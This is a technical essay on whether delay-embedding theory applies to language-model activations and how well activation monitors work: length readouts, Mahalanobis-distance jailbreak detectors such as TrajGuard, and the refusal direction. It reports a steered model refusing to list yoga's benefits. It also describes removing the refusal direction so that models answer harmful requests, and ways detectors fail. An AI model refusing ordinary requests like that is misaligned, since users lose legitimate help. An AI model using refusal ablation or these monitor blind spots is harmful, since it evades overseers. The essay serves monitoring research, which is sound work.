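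A higher δ does not guarantee better forecasts either. Shaa and Guet fitted equations to noisy records of x from the Lorenz and Rössler systems and ran the equations forward. The median δ for x is about 1,800 times higher in Rössler than in Lorenz. With noise at 15% of the signal's standard deviation, the best Rössler forecast lasted 10 time units and the best Lorenz forecast 4.2. But errors grow much faster in the Lorenz system. Relative to the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) in each system, the Lorenz forecast lasted longer, at 3.8 times that period compared with only 0.7 for Rössler.

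### Choosing by entropy

*Kolmogorov–Sinai entropies identify optimal observables for prediction and dynamics reconstruction* (Topel, 2026) proposes a way to choose a series without the system's equations. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, the average rate at which a system produces new information, is at most the sum of the system's positive Lyapunov exponents. If a Lyapunov exponent is λ, a small gap between trajectories grows like e^(λt). Topel estimates this sum from each candidate series and picks the series with the lowest estimate. Noise puts a small error into the delay vector, and the error grows at these rates and carries over when the delay vector is mapped back to the full state. A series with lower exponents should therefore give a smaller error in the reconstructed state.

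Topel proves a theorem to this effect, but one of its assumptions is that every candidate gives a true embedding. Smooth changes of coordinates leave Lyapunov exponents unchanged, so all the candidates would then have the same entropy, and the theorem would have little basis for ranking them. Topel accepts this for clean, well-sampled data and applies the criterion to estimated entropies, which differ when data are noisy or limited. The case for the method therefore depends on its experiments.

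The strongest result comes from a simulated chain molecule with 24 carbon atoms. A neural network reconstructed the molecule's full configuration from each of 21 candidate distances between the first carbon and a later one. The rank correlation between estimated entropy and reconstruction error was 0.89, and it rose to 0.97 when Topel added noise with a tenth of the signal's variance. Choosing well reduced the error only modestly, from 0.109 nanometers for the distance with the highest entropy to 0.094 for the one with the lowest. The 21 distances also form a single family ordered by length, so they are not 21 independent tests.

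The other systems gave weaker support. For 20 Lorenz readouts, the correlation was −0.33 without noise, which is not statistically significant. It was 0.62 when the noise variance was a thousandth of the signal variance, and close to zero when the ratio was a tenth or more. In a model of a three-species food chain, the correlation was 0.62 without noise and had vanished by the time the ratio reached a thousandth.

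Topel interprets the clean Lorenz result as a sign that all the readouts reconstruct the system about equally well. That can't be true of z, because both lobes are equally likely given its history. The guess for x and y with the smallest mean squared error is therefore zero, which is wrong almost everywhere. More than half of the 20 readouts share this symmetry. The lack of correlation shows only that entropy didn't predict the errors, which may still have differed widely.

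### Noise, delay and length

Botvinick-Greenhouse and colleagues stress that Takens's theorem assumes exact readings from a system without random disturbances. Shaa and Guet's Lorenz experiment illustrates the effect of noise. Their method writes the third derivative of x as a ratio of two polynomials, and the true denominator is a multiple of x. On clean data, they recovered the coefficients to within 0.005%. With 15% noise, the error was 28%, and the fitted denominator reached zero in the wrong place. The longest accurate forecast fell from the full 20 time units tested to 4.2, even with the best of 5,000 noisy records.

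In theory almost any delay between readings works, but when the readings are noisy, the choice of delay matters a great deal. Suppose the state is the phase of a cycle and we read its sine. Phases of 30° and 150° both read 0.5. A quarter of a period later they read 0.87 and −0.87, which are easy to tell apart. After only a hundredth of a period they read 0.55 and 0.44, which noise of 0.1 would make hard to distinguish. After half a period both read −0.5, so we still can't tell them apart. In a chaotic system a very long delay also fails, because small errors grow so much that the later reading carries little information about the earlier state.

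There is no agreed rule for choosing the delay. Shaa and Guet took the first delay at which the mutual information between a reading and its delayed copy reaches a local minimum, which was 0.16 time units for the Lorenz system and 0.84 for the Rössler system. Topel took the first delay at which the correlation between a reading and its delayed copy falls below 0.2. *Prediction in Projection* (2018) calls it far from trivial to find good values for the delay and the number of readings. Even so, forecasts from delay vectors have worked well on varied records, including measles outbreaks and laser intensity.

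The usual way to choose the number of readings is the false-nearest-neighbour test:

1. Build delay vectors with k readings and find each vector's nearest neighbour.
2. Add one more reading to every vector.
3. Count the pairs that jump far apart. They were neighbours only because k readings were too few to separate them.
4. Increase k until almost no such pairs are left.

In the sine example, the phases 30° and 150° give the same value with one reading, but they are 1.73 apart with two readings taken a quarter-period from each other, so they are false neighbours at k = 1. For x in the Lorenz and Rössler systems, Shaa and Guet found that the share of false neighbours fell below 1% at three readings. The Lorenz attractor has a dimension of about 2.06, so the theorem of Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli requires five readings, and the probabilistic version requires three.

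The series also has to be long enough for the system to return close to states it has already visited. If d is the attractor's dimension, it takes on the order of 10ᵈ readings for a state to have a neighbour within a tenth of the attractor's width. That is about a hundred readings for a two-dimensional attractor and ten billion for a ten-dimensional one. The turbulence experiment that Takens cites had 8,192 readings.

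A readout can pass the false-nearest-neighbour test and still be useless for the target. Mirror-image states of the Lorenz system have identical z histories, so adding more readings never separates them and the test never classifies them as false neighbours. In the shrinking disc, each linear reading predicts the next one perfectly, so the test indicates that a single reading is enough. In both cases the series is a complete record of something simpler than the full state. No test that uses only the readout's history can detect this, so the operator needs a second measurement or labelled examples of the target.

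## Do these results carry over to language models?

The guarantees mostly don't carry over to language models, but the counterexamples do. Takens's theorem applies to a closed system that follows one smooth, invertible rule on a fixed set of states. A language model fails to meet at least one of these conditions, whether we follow it across tokens or across layers. Some of these failures are harmless, either because later theorems cover them or because the model's operator has information that an experimenter with a tank of fluid lacks.

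### The state over tokens

A state has to contain everything that determines the next step, apart from outside inputs. A model's next activation depends on more than the current one, because attention at every layer also reads from earlier positions. The model stores what attention reads from those positions in a cache. So the state is the cache or, equivalently, the text so far, because the model can rebuild the cache from the text.

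A transformer's key-value cache grows with every token, so the model never returns to an earlier state, and the set of states has no fixed dimension. State-space models fit the theorem better in this respect because their memory stays the same size from token to token.

If the context has a maximum length and the oldest token drops out, the rule also has no inverse, because two contexts that differ only in their oldest token become identical when the same token follows both. This matters little, because Takens later proved a version of his theorem for rules without an inverse, which Cliff, Prokopenko and Fitch (2016) restate in *Inferring Coupling of Distributed Dynamical Systems via Transfer Entropy*. It shows that enough successive readings determine the state at the end of the series, which is the state a monitor needs.

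If the state is taken to be text, the set of states has dimension zero, because there are finitely many texts up to any given length and so the states are isolated points. By the formula 2d + 1, a single reading is then enough, which is correct in principle. Two activations have the same projection onto a direction r only if r is exactly perpendicular to the difference between them, and almost no direction is perpendicular to any of a finite list of differences. One projection, read to unlimited precision, would therefore identify the whole text, as long as different texts always produce different activations.

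### One activation determines the text

These results almost surely carry over to language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves this for the activation at a prompt's last token. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which means that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. The paper rules out the first case by showing how to construct, for any pair of prompts, weights that give them different activations. Randomly drawn starting weights therefore give the two prompts different activations with probability one. The paper also proves that this remains true after a finite number of gradient-descent steps.

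They compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error, in about 28 seconds per prompt. Their program tries candidate tokens at each position until the resulting activation matches the recorded one, so it needs the activations at every position. The last activation alone is enough in theory, but they leave an efficient way to use it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats it as settled that a unique answer exists, and treats computing it as the hard part.

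These results concern the full vector. A one-number readout keeps the uniqueness only if its precision is unlimited. Models commonly store activations as 16-bit numbers, which have at most 65,536 possible values. Such a readout can't give 100,000 prompts separate readings, or even distinguish all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary. Limited precision also caused the weakly coupled linear system to fail, even though it passed the rank test.

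A monitor doesn't need to recover the text. The activation determines the text, and the text determines the probability of every continuation, so the probability that the model will comply with a request is also a function of the activation. But that function could be as complicated as running the rest of the model, so its existence is no evidence that a projection approximates it well.

### Tokens as an outside drive

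Takens's theorem describes a system that runs without outside input, but a language model takes in a new token at every step. A user may have written that token, or the model may have sampled it from its own probabilities, so the same state can lead to many different next states.

It is tempting to enlarge the state until it includes whatever produces the tokens, and then apply Takens's theorem to the whole. Stark (1999), in *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. I. Deterministic Forcing*, explains why this fails. Write a driven system as

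x(t+1) = f(x(t), y(t)),  y(t+1) = g(y(t))

where x is the part we measure and y is a driver that x doesn't affect. Takens's theorem promises that some system and readout arbitrarily close to these will work. But in that nearby system x may influence y, and the nearby readout may depend directly on y. For a pendulum driven by a motor, this would mean an instrument whose reading changes with the phase of the motor even when the pendulum is in the same position. Real instruments don't behave this way, so the promise is about the wrong systems.

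Stark proved two replacements. Let x have dimension m and y have dimension n.

- If the driver is unknown but follows a deterministic rule of its own, 2(m + n) + 1 readings of x generically recover both x and y. The driver's short cycles must be isolated from each other and meet a condition like the one Takens places on rest states.
- If the observer knows the driver's state, 2m + 1 readings generically recover x, for almost every state of the driver.

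With m = 3 and n = 10, the first theorem requires 27 readings and the second requires 7. Both exclude systems whose states are isolated points, because a continuous rule on isolated points can't respond to a gradual change in the driver. To apply them to a language model, we would have to describe the model's state by its cache or activations rather than its text.

The theorem for unknown drivers doesn't cover random sampling, which follows no finite-dimensional rule. *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. II. Stochastic Forcing* (Stark, Broomhead and Davies, 2003) proves versions for random drivers, including iterated function systems, in which each random draw selects one of several maps. A language model has this form, with one map for each token in the vocabulary, except that its cache grows.

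However, the observer must know the random sequence, as Richter and Schreiber explain in *Phase space embedding of electrocardiograms*. They use the example of a point that rotates by a fixed angle at each step while its distance from the center changes at random. Suppose the angle is a quarter-turn anticlockwise, the sensor measures the first coordinate, and two successive readings are 3 and −4. If the distance from the center stayed the same, the point started at (3, 4). If the distance doubled, it started at (3, 2). We can't tell which starting point is right without knowing how the distance changed.

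*Delay embedding in the presence of dynamical noise* (Muldoon, Broomhead and colleagues, 1998) proves a theorem for systems that receive an independent random push at every step, but the theorem requires several signals recorded together rather than one.

The drive can sometimes be inferred from the record alone. Richter and Schreiber simulated a damped oscillator that receives kicks of random strength at random times. When the kicks were at least one full period apart, the oscillator settled between them, and the delay vectors formed a clear two-dimensional surface even though the method had no information about the kicks. When the kicks were never more than half a period apart, no clear structure appeared. A language model receives a token at every step, which seems closer to the second case.

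An operator who logs every token knows the drive. If the operator also has the weights, they can rerun the model and compute every activation exactly, so there is no hidden state to reconstruct. The operator still lacks the function that maps this state to the target, whereas Takens's experimenter lacked the state of the fluid itself.

The theorems would matter more for a monitor that stores only its readout and discards the text, to save space or protect users' privacy. Such a monitor has one signal and an unknown random drive, so it does not meet Stark and colleagues' condition that the driving sequence be known.

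### What output text reveals about the context

Users usually see a model's text but not its activations. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025), in *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*, asked whether the output text determines the model's state, which they define as a sliding window of the last c tokens. They point out that this state is a copy of the data and that the activations are a function of the state. Their results therefore concern what can be inferred about other tokens from output tokens, and do not directly apply to a projection or a probe.

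Liu and colleagues' first theorem covers a standard model that chooses each token by a deterministic rule. After t steps, the output determines the last t tokens of the state, and once t reaches the window length c, it determines the whole state. This is because every output token enters the window. If the window holds three tokens and starts with an unseen prompt A B C, then after the outputs D, E and F it contains only D E F. They call such a system reconstructible. Observability also requires the output to determine the starting state, and here A B C may remain unknown.

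Another theorem covers models that feed back a continuous vector, a linear function of the last output, instead of a token. For some models and some linear functions, the output text determines neither the starting state nor the current one. So the first theorem doesn't extend to all models with continuous feedback, though a particular one may still be reconstructible.

Hidden prompts cause a similar problem. A system prompt (an instruction that the provider places before the user's text) stays in the state, so visible tokens never fill the whole window. Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, both now old models. Each run used one of 100 one-token hidden prompts, followed by a visible sentence, and the model always chose its most likely next token. They looked for the largest group of hidden prompts that gave identical output for up to 100 tokens.

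| What the observer doesn't know | Largest indistinguishable group, GPT-2 | Largest indistinguishable group, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden one-token prompt | 35% | 20% |
| A hidden vector, the average of ten random tokens' vectors | 70% | 15% |
| One setting of a continuous feedback loop, with 20 possible values | 80% | 30% |

Some of this ambiguity may be harmless. A single hidden token often has too little influence to change which word is most likely, and a readout doesn't need to distinguish prompts that always lead to the same behavior.

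A developer who monitors activations has more information than Liu and colleagues' outside observer. The developer knows the system prompt, and Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that two hidden prompts made of different tokens almost surely produce different activations, even when they produce the same visible text. This is a good reason to monitor activations as well as output, but it doesn't show that any particular one-number readout picks up the difference.

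### Layers as time steps

The model samples no tokens between layers, and the activation has the same number of entries at every layer. Earlier positions influence later ones but not the reverse, so the path of one token's activation through the layers has the one-way structure of Stark's driven system, with the earlier positions as the driver.

These results are hard to carry over to language models because every layer has its own weights, so the rule that updates the activations changes from layer to layer. Fernando and Guitchounts (*Transformer Dynamics*, 2025) treated the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B as a dynamical system and measured how it changes with depth. They recorded the activation twice per layer at the last token of 1,000 text samples, which gave 64 vectors of 4,096 numbers for each sample. The change from one vector to the next grew with depth, most steeply in the final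 third of the model.

Fernando and Guitchounts also moved activations to other points and let the remaining layers run. Activations displaced at the first layer or layer 7 moved back towards their original positions. Those displaced at later layers moved systematically, but not back to where they had been. Fernando and Guitchounts call this result preliminary, and it comes from one model, but it suggests that a stability property measured in the early layers may not hold in the later ones.

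The series is also short. The condition of 2d + 1 readings limits the dimension d to 15 with 32 readings and to 31 with 64. Neighboring readings also overlap. Fernando and Guitchounts found correlations above 0.8 between an entry's values at successive steps even in the early layers, and higher ones later. Once there is noise, a second reading that nearly repeats the first adds little, as with the sine wave sampled a hundredth of a period apart.

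An operator can compensate for the short series by using many prompts. Each layer applies the same weights to every prompt, so the series from thousands of prompts line up layer by layer, and the operator can fit a decoder to them using labelled examples. But this is ordinary supervised learning, so its success depends on the examples.

### How many readings would it take?

Over tokens the series can be long, so the question is whether the dimension is low enough. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, measured one kind of dimension. Take a sequence of points and let S(ε) be the share of pairs that lie within a distance ε of each other. The correlation dimension is the exponent d in

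S(ε) ∝ εᵈ as ε → 0

Doubling ε doubles the number of close pairs if the points fill a line (d = 1) and quadruples it if they fill a surface (d = 2).

Du and Tanaka-Ishii had the model read 60 long articles from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Each of their points was the model's log-probabilities for every possible next token at one position in the text. Well-trained models gave a dimension of about 6.5 on these articles. The dimension was about 5 for computer code and more than 10 for randomly shuffled text.

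There are several reasons not to treat 6.5 as the dimension of the model's state. If it were, 14 readings would be enough to satisfy Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli's condition, and 7 would be enough for the probabilistic version. But the models were reading text that people had written, so the figure describes their response to outside input rather than the motion of a closed system. A low correlation dimension also doesn't imply a deterministic rule. Du and Tanaka-Ishii report values below 2 for a Pólya urn, a random process in which each outcome makes the same outcome more likely next time. The dimension also varies with the text, ranging from 3.3 to 8.3 across the articles for Qwen2.5-32B.

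Too little data would also be a problem. A rule of thumb is that a dimension of d requires 10ᵈ readings before a typical state has a close neighbor, so a dimension of 6.5 requires about 3 million tokens. The articles supplied at most 20,000 tokens each.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii checked their result against delay embedding by joining three or five successive log-probability vectors into one longer vector and measuring the dimension again. The slope hardly changed at small distances, so they concluded that a single vector already contains enough information to measure the dimension. But each of these vectors has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, typically tens of thousands. A series of single numbers has a dimension of at most one, so recovering a higher dimension from it would require delays. Du and Tanaka-Ishii didn't test whether this works, and they warn that in practice delay embedding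 gives satisfactory results only for simple, low-dimensional systems. It tends to overestimate the dimension of noisy, high-dimensional ones.

The earlier paper *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models* did find delay embeddings in transformers, but they reconstructed the system behind the input rather than the model's own dynamics. Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024) trained small one-layer transformers and state-space models to predict the next value of one noisy Lorenz variable. They then trained decoders to estimate the two unseen variables from the output of the layer that combines past inputs. The state-space models allowed better estimates from the start, while the transformers began poorly and improved with training. Networks that allowed better estimates of the unseen variables also tended to predict better, with a correlation of 0.76.

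A transformer can learn to reconstruct the system that produced its input, but a monitor has to recover part of the network's own state from a single number read from it. The Lorenz system also differs from a language model in having only three variables and no external input.

### What survives

The negative results carry over to language models because they don't depend on any of the assumptions that language models break. If two runs give the same readings at every step but differ in the target, no decoder can use those readings to tell the runs apart, regardless of the model's dimension or the length of the record. The causes of this failure in the small examples, such as a symmetry that reverses the target but leaves the readout unchanged, can also occur in a model with billions of weights.

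An operator can look for such failures by collecting labelled runs and searching for pairs with nearly matching readout histories but different targets. If there are many such pairs, the readout is unsuitable for that target, and a more elaborate decoder won't help. A search that finds none covers only the kinds of text in the sample, so a new style of jailbreak might still produce such a pair.

A readout that doesn't meet the theorems' conditions may still be useful, though. *Prediction in Projection* found that forecasts from incomplete delay embeddings can be surprisingly accurate, even though these embeddings don't recover the full state. As in the linear examples, one or two readings may be enough for the target, but only experiments on the particular readout and target can settle this.

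## What do the length of an activation and its distance from normal reveal?

An activation's length is its distance from the origin, so an operator can compute it without examples or labels. Its distance from normal is how far it lies from the average activation on harmless text, which the operator has to estimate first.

### What length discards

Length discards direction, so it couldn't separate compliance from refusal in the two-path example. A long record of lengths may still reveal something about direction, unless the rule that moves the activation has the same symmetry as the readout, as the quarter-turn rule did.

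Suppose a rule doubles an activation's first number at each step and leaves the second unchanged. The activations (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. One step later they are (6, 4) and (8, 3), with lengths of about 7.2 and 8.5, so the second reading distinguishes them. The activations (3, 4) and (3, −4), however, have equal lengths at every step, because they differ only in the sign of the second number, which the rule never changes and which doesn't affect length.

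A transformer's layers don't act the same way in all directions. Rotating an activation without also rotating the weights applied to it will generally change the lengths of activations at later layers. We therefore can't use symmetry to determine how much we can learn from a record of lengths, and have to measure it.

An activation's length may reveal little because it may hardly vary. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Guda reports that the activations of the models tested have nearly equal lengths and so lie in a thin shell. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found this to be roughly true of Llama and Qwen models in the middle and later layers, but lengths in Gemma varied much more. On each of seven models, they also trained probes to detect truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity from the full activation, the activation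 rescaled to length one, or the length alone. The probes given rescaled activations worked about as well as those given full ones, while those given only the length stayed near chance.

A linear probe on a single number can only apply a cutoff, so it would miss a concept that makes some activations unusually short and others unusually long. Still, this is fairly strong evidence against using length to detect what a text is about.

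### Normalisation and very large coordinates

Part of the explanation is that models rescale each activation before a layer uses it. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* gives the formula for the common version, RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / rms(h),  with rms(h) = √(‖h‖²/d + ε)

Here d is the number of entries in h, g is a learned list of weights, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant. Doubling h also doubles rms(h), so the layer receives almost exactly the same input. Models usually apply the same step before the unembedding matrix, so the length of the final activation usually has almost no effect on the next token.

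Length still matters between layers. Each layer adds its output to the activation as it was before rescaling, so the same output turns a longer activation less. For example, adding (0, 5) to (10, 0) turns the direction by 27°, while adding it to (20, 0) turns the direction by only 14°.

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) moved activations in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a small open model, by a fixed distance, changing either only their length or only their direction. The activations typically had lengths of 15 to 25. A move of 1 raised the model's next-token loss by 0.009 when it changed length and by 0.368 when it changed direction.

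Grammar showed the opposite pattern. The model normally prefers correct sentences to incorrect ones, such as "The dogs run" to "The dogs runs", 89.5% of the time. After a move of 5, this fell to 69.1% when the move changed the activation's length and 87.9% when it changed the direction. So length does affect the computation. But Pythia uses an older form of normalisation, and Vardhan and Teja found different patterns in models with RMSNorm, so the grammar result may not apply to Llama or Qwen.

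Another difficulty is that a few coordinates, called massive activations, can dominate the length. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes them as outliers that are often several orders of magnitude larger than usual and appear only in intermediate layers. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), they start at one layer and persist because later layers add to the stream instead of replacing it. They tend to occur at attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention.

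If all 4,096 entries of an activation have size 1, its length is 64, and doubling every entry doubles the length. If one entry is 1,000 instead, the length is 1,002, and doubling the other 4,095 entries raises it by only 0.6%, to 1,008. An operator who averages lengths over a prompt should therefore first check for tokens whose activations contain such a large entry, and probably leave them out.

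### Length as a sign of effort

The best case for length comes from *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, ICML 2026). They propose that activations get longer when a model is reasoning hard. To test this, they took a second measure of reasoning from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions called features. They had models answer questions with and without written reasoning, then picked the five features in each layer whose strength rose most when the model wrote out its reasoning.

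Feature strength and length both rose sharply in about the last quarter of the layers, and their rank correlation across layers was 0.84 to 0.88 in four models. This is limited evidence of a link, because two quantities that both increase with depth will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. A comparison within one layer is more convincing. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, activations had greater length throughout the answers with reasoning than in those without. Length in the last quarter of the layers also had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.67 with the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction, which tends to be high at important steps in an argument.

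Zhang and colleagues explain the link with a version of Pythagoras's theorem. They split the average activation during reasoning into a base part and a reasoning part:

‖base + reasoning‖² = ‖base‖² + ‖reasoning‖² + 2(base · reasoning)

If the two parts are nearly perpendicular, the last term is small and the reasoning part makes the activation longer. The measured lengths were about 186 for the base and 117 for the reasoning part, with a cosine of 0.057 between them. Their sum has a length of about 225, which is 21% more than the base alone.

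Any other perpendicular part of length 117 would produce the same total length, whether it came from reasoning, a change of language or an intention to deceive, so the length can show that something was added but not what it was. The theorem also applies to the length of an average activation, whereas a monitor measures the length at each token. The two can differ a lot if the activations point in different directions.

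For their causal test, Zhang and colleagues shrank some activations in the last quarter of the layers to a tenth of their length while the model worked. They chose either the longest ones or the same share at random. These are the accuracies with about 1% of tokens shrunk in each of those layers:

| Test | Qwen3-8B, unchanged | Random 1% | Longest 1% | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, unchanged | Random 1% | Longest 1% |
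|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 54.7% | 41.8% | 11.8% | 50.5% | 48.6% | 47.6% |
| BBH (mixed hard reasoning) | 84.7% | 75.2% | 51.8% | 70.5% | 69.1% | 66.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.9% | 89.5% | 83.8% | 88.3% | 86.1% | 84.9% |

In Qwen3-8B, shrinking the longest activations does far more damage. The difference is small in the Llama model, but in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Llama model's reasoning features separate clearly only in the last few layers.

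The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the group with the longest activations also received the larger change. Cutting an activation of length 300 to a tenth moves it by 270, while cutting one of length 100 moves it by 90. Vardhan and Teja matched the size of their changes to avoid this. Because of normalisation, shrinking an activation to a tenth also makes everything that later layers add count for about ten times as much relative to what was there before. The test shows that tokens with long activations matter to the answer, but I would not read it as showing that the model uses length itself to reason.

 

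A monitor that relies on length also needs a cutoff that adapts to the task, because lengths that are high for one kind of question can be ordinary for another. Zhang and colleagues treat a token as a peak when its length exceeds the upper quartile of lengths in the current answer by 1.5 times the interquartile range. One of their methods runs a layer again at each peak, which raised Qwen3-4B's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest from 60% to 70%. With a fixed cutoff taken from a different test, the score fell to 23%.

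More effort doesn't mean a better answer, either. The same method lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a test of factual recall from 28.8% to 25.2%, and Zhang and colleagues say that length measures deliberation, not correctness. Length looks even weaker as a guide to individual predictions. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, length has a partial correlation of −0.002 with the prediction's loss, compared with 0.282 for a learned readout. However, the controls include length itself, which all but guarantees that the figure for length will be near zero.

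### Length and jailbreaks

For a safety monitor, it matters more whether jailbreaks change an activation's length than whether effort does, because effort is not a safety property. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) measured the length at every layer and token position in three instruction-tuned models, then compared the averages for jailbreak prompts with those for harmless ones. The averages looked broadly similar, especially for Llama and Mistral, but differed consistently at particular layers and positions.

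Those differences are weak evidence that an alarm based on length would work. Two averages can differ even when the values for individual prompts overlap almost completely, and Kadali and Papalexakis report no detection rate for length alone. Their detector uses 20 numbers per prompt, extracted from the full activations, so its results can't be credited to length. A version that skips suspicious layers blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted 6 of 100 harmless prompts.

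On this evidence, an activation's length can roughly gauge how hard a model is working, when compared with other tokens at the same layer in the same answer. But the answers that Zhang and colleagues compared also differed in their visible text, so nobody yet knows whether length would reveal effort that doesn't show in the text.

### Distance from a benign reference

Measuring from the average harmless activation instead of the origin makes the readout more useful. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

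d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the average of the reference activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction and how their entries vary together. Dividing by Σ gives more weight to differences from μ in directions where harmless activations vary little.

Suppose harmless activations average (4, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 in the first number, 0.5 in the second, and no correlation. The activations (6, 0) and (4, 2) are both two units from the average. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4, so the second is much more unusual.

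But (4, −2) also has a distance of 4. A single distance measures how unusual an activation is but not in what way, so a harmless poem in a rare dialect could score as high as a jailbreak. A second distance, measured from the average of harmful activations, can help distinguish such cases. If harmful activations average (4, 3) with the same spread, then (4, 2) lies 2 from that average and (4, −2) lies 10 from it. Subtracting the harmful distance from the harmless one gives 2 for (4, 2) and −6 for (4, −2).

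This contrast is closer to a projection than it looks. If both groups have the same covariance, the difference between the squared distances is

d_B² − d_M² = 2(μ_M − μ_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant

where B stands for benign and M for malicious. The terms that are quadratic in h cancel, leaving a position along one fixed direction. The contrast adds something beyond a linear probe only when the two groups have different spreads.

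### A streaming detector

*TrajGuard* applies this contrast while a model generates text. Its reference groups come from 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. A covariance matrix for activations with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million distinct values, too many to estimate reliably from so few examples, so the method first reduces each activation to 64 numbers. The detector therefore misses any change in the directions this step drops.

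At each token, the detector computes the contrast in eight layers, smooths it over eight tokens, averages the layers and blends the result with earlier scores. If three consecutive scores exceed a threshold, the detector pauses the answer. A language model, by default the monitored model, then reads the prompt and the partial answer and decides whether to end it.

The tests covered 12 kinds of jailbreak, built around 100 harmful requests, on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attacks succeeded 52% to 75% of the time on average without a defence, depending on the model, and 2% to 10% of the time with *TrajGuard*. The paper's headline defence rate of 95% is the share of attacks that failed, including those that would have failed without it, so it isn't a detection rate.

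The judge filters out most of the distance score's false alarms. On Vicuna-7B, the full system added 1.0 percentage point of false alarms across two sets of harmless prompts, while the distance score alone added 18.4 points. The designers had set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of benign scores, aiming for at most 0.5% false alarms. Repeated readings and the choice of prompts probably each explain part of the gap. Ordinary instructions triggered the judge 0.06 times per prompt, but safe questions on sensitive subjects triggered it 0.47 times.

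That pattern suggests that the score mostly tracks resemblance to harmful requests, which is what its reference groups represent. An operator can use it to decide where to look more closely, but the judge determines whether the model is actually giving harmful help. The judge can also be the weak point. When the researchers replaced it with a specially trained one, success rates for two of the hardest attacks on Vicuna-7B fell from 13% to 7% and from 16% to 0%. The distance score must already have flagged many of the answers that the original judge missed.

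At the end of the prompt, jailbreaks often look benign on this measure, and they move towards the malicious group only as the model writes its answer. In tests that capped answers at around 128 tokens, detection typically took 18 to 33 tokens, and about 86 for the slowest kind of attack. An operator who streams text straight to the user would have shown most of the answer before detecting that kind. Requiring only one high score instead of three cut attack success on Vicuna-7B from 5% to 2%, but raised the added false alarms from 1.5 to 8.9 percentage points.

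## What does movement along a refusal or persona direction reveal?

An activation's length and its distance from normal can show that something has changed, but not what. A projection is more specific, because researchers choose its direction to represent a particular property. The refusal direction is the most studied, but it is known mostly from experiments that changed models' activations, which is a different task from reading them.

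### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each template token after the user's text. They then kept the direction that best turned refusal on and off.

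To turn refusal off, they removed the component along that direction, r, from every activation at every layer and token:

h′ = h − (r·h)r

After this step, r·h′ is always zero. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions before it, but answered many of them afterward. When Arditi and colleagues instead added the difference of averages to the activations at one layer, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, stating that yoga could be dangerous.

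Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does. They say it remains unclear what it represents, and that it could be harm or danger rather than refusal.

### Why control isn't measurement

These experiments show that changing the projection changes the behavior. A monitor relies on the converse, that the projection differs whenever the behavior does. The converse fails if anything else also affects the behavior.

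Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of Llama-2-70B so that no layer could write along r, which fixes the projection at zero for every input. The edited model complied with 4% of 159 harmful requests with its default system prompt and 63% without it, but a monitor reading r·h would get zero in both conditions.

The projection can also be inadequate in an unedited model. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for how harmful the request is and one for how strongly the model tends to refuse it.

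| Case | Activation | Projection onto refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, refused | (5, 5) | 5 |
| Harmful request, answered | (5, 0) | 0 |
| Harmless request, answered | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Harmless request, refused | (0, 5) | 5 |

Changing the second number switches refusal on or off in every row. But the number is the same for a harmless request as for a harmful one that the model is about to answer, and a misuse monitor has to tell those two apart.

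### Harmfulness and refusal

Real activations look much like this table. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected all four kinds of case. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model then refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template tokens after the instruction, they clustered by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was about 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular.

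Zhao and colleagues then appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm and allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request about making a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". A commenter on their LessWrong post objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting words of refusal.

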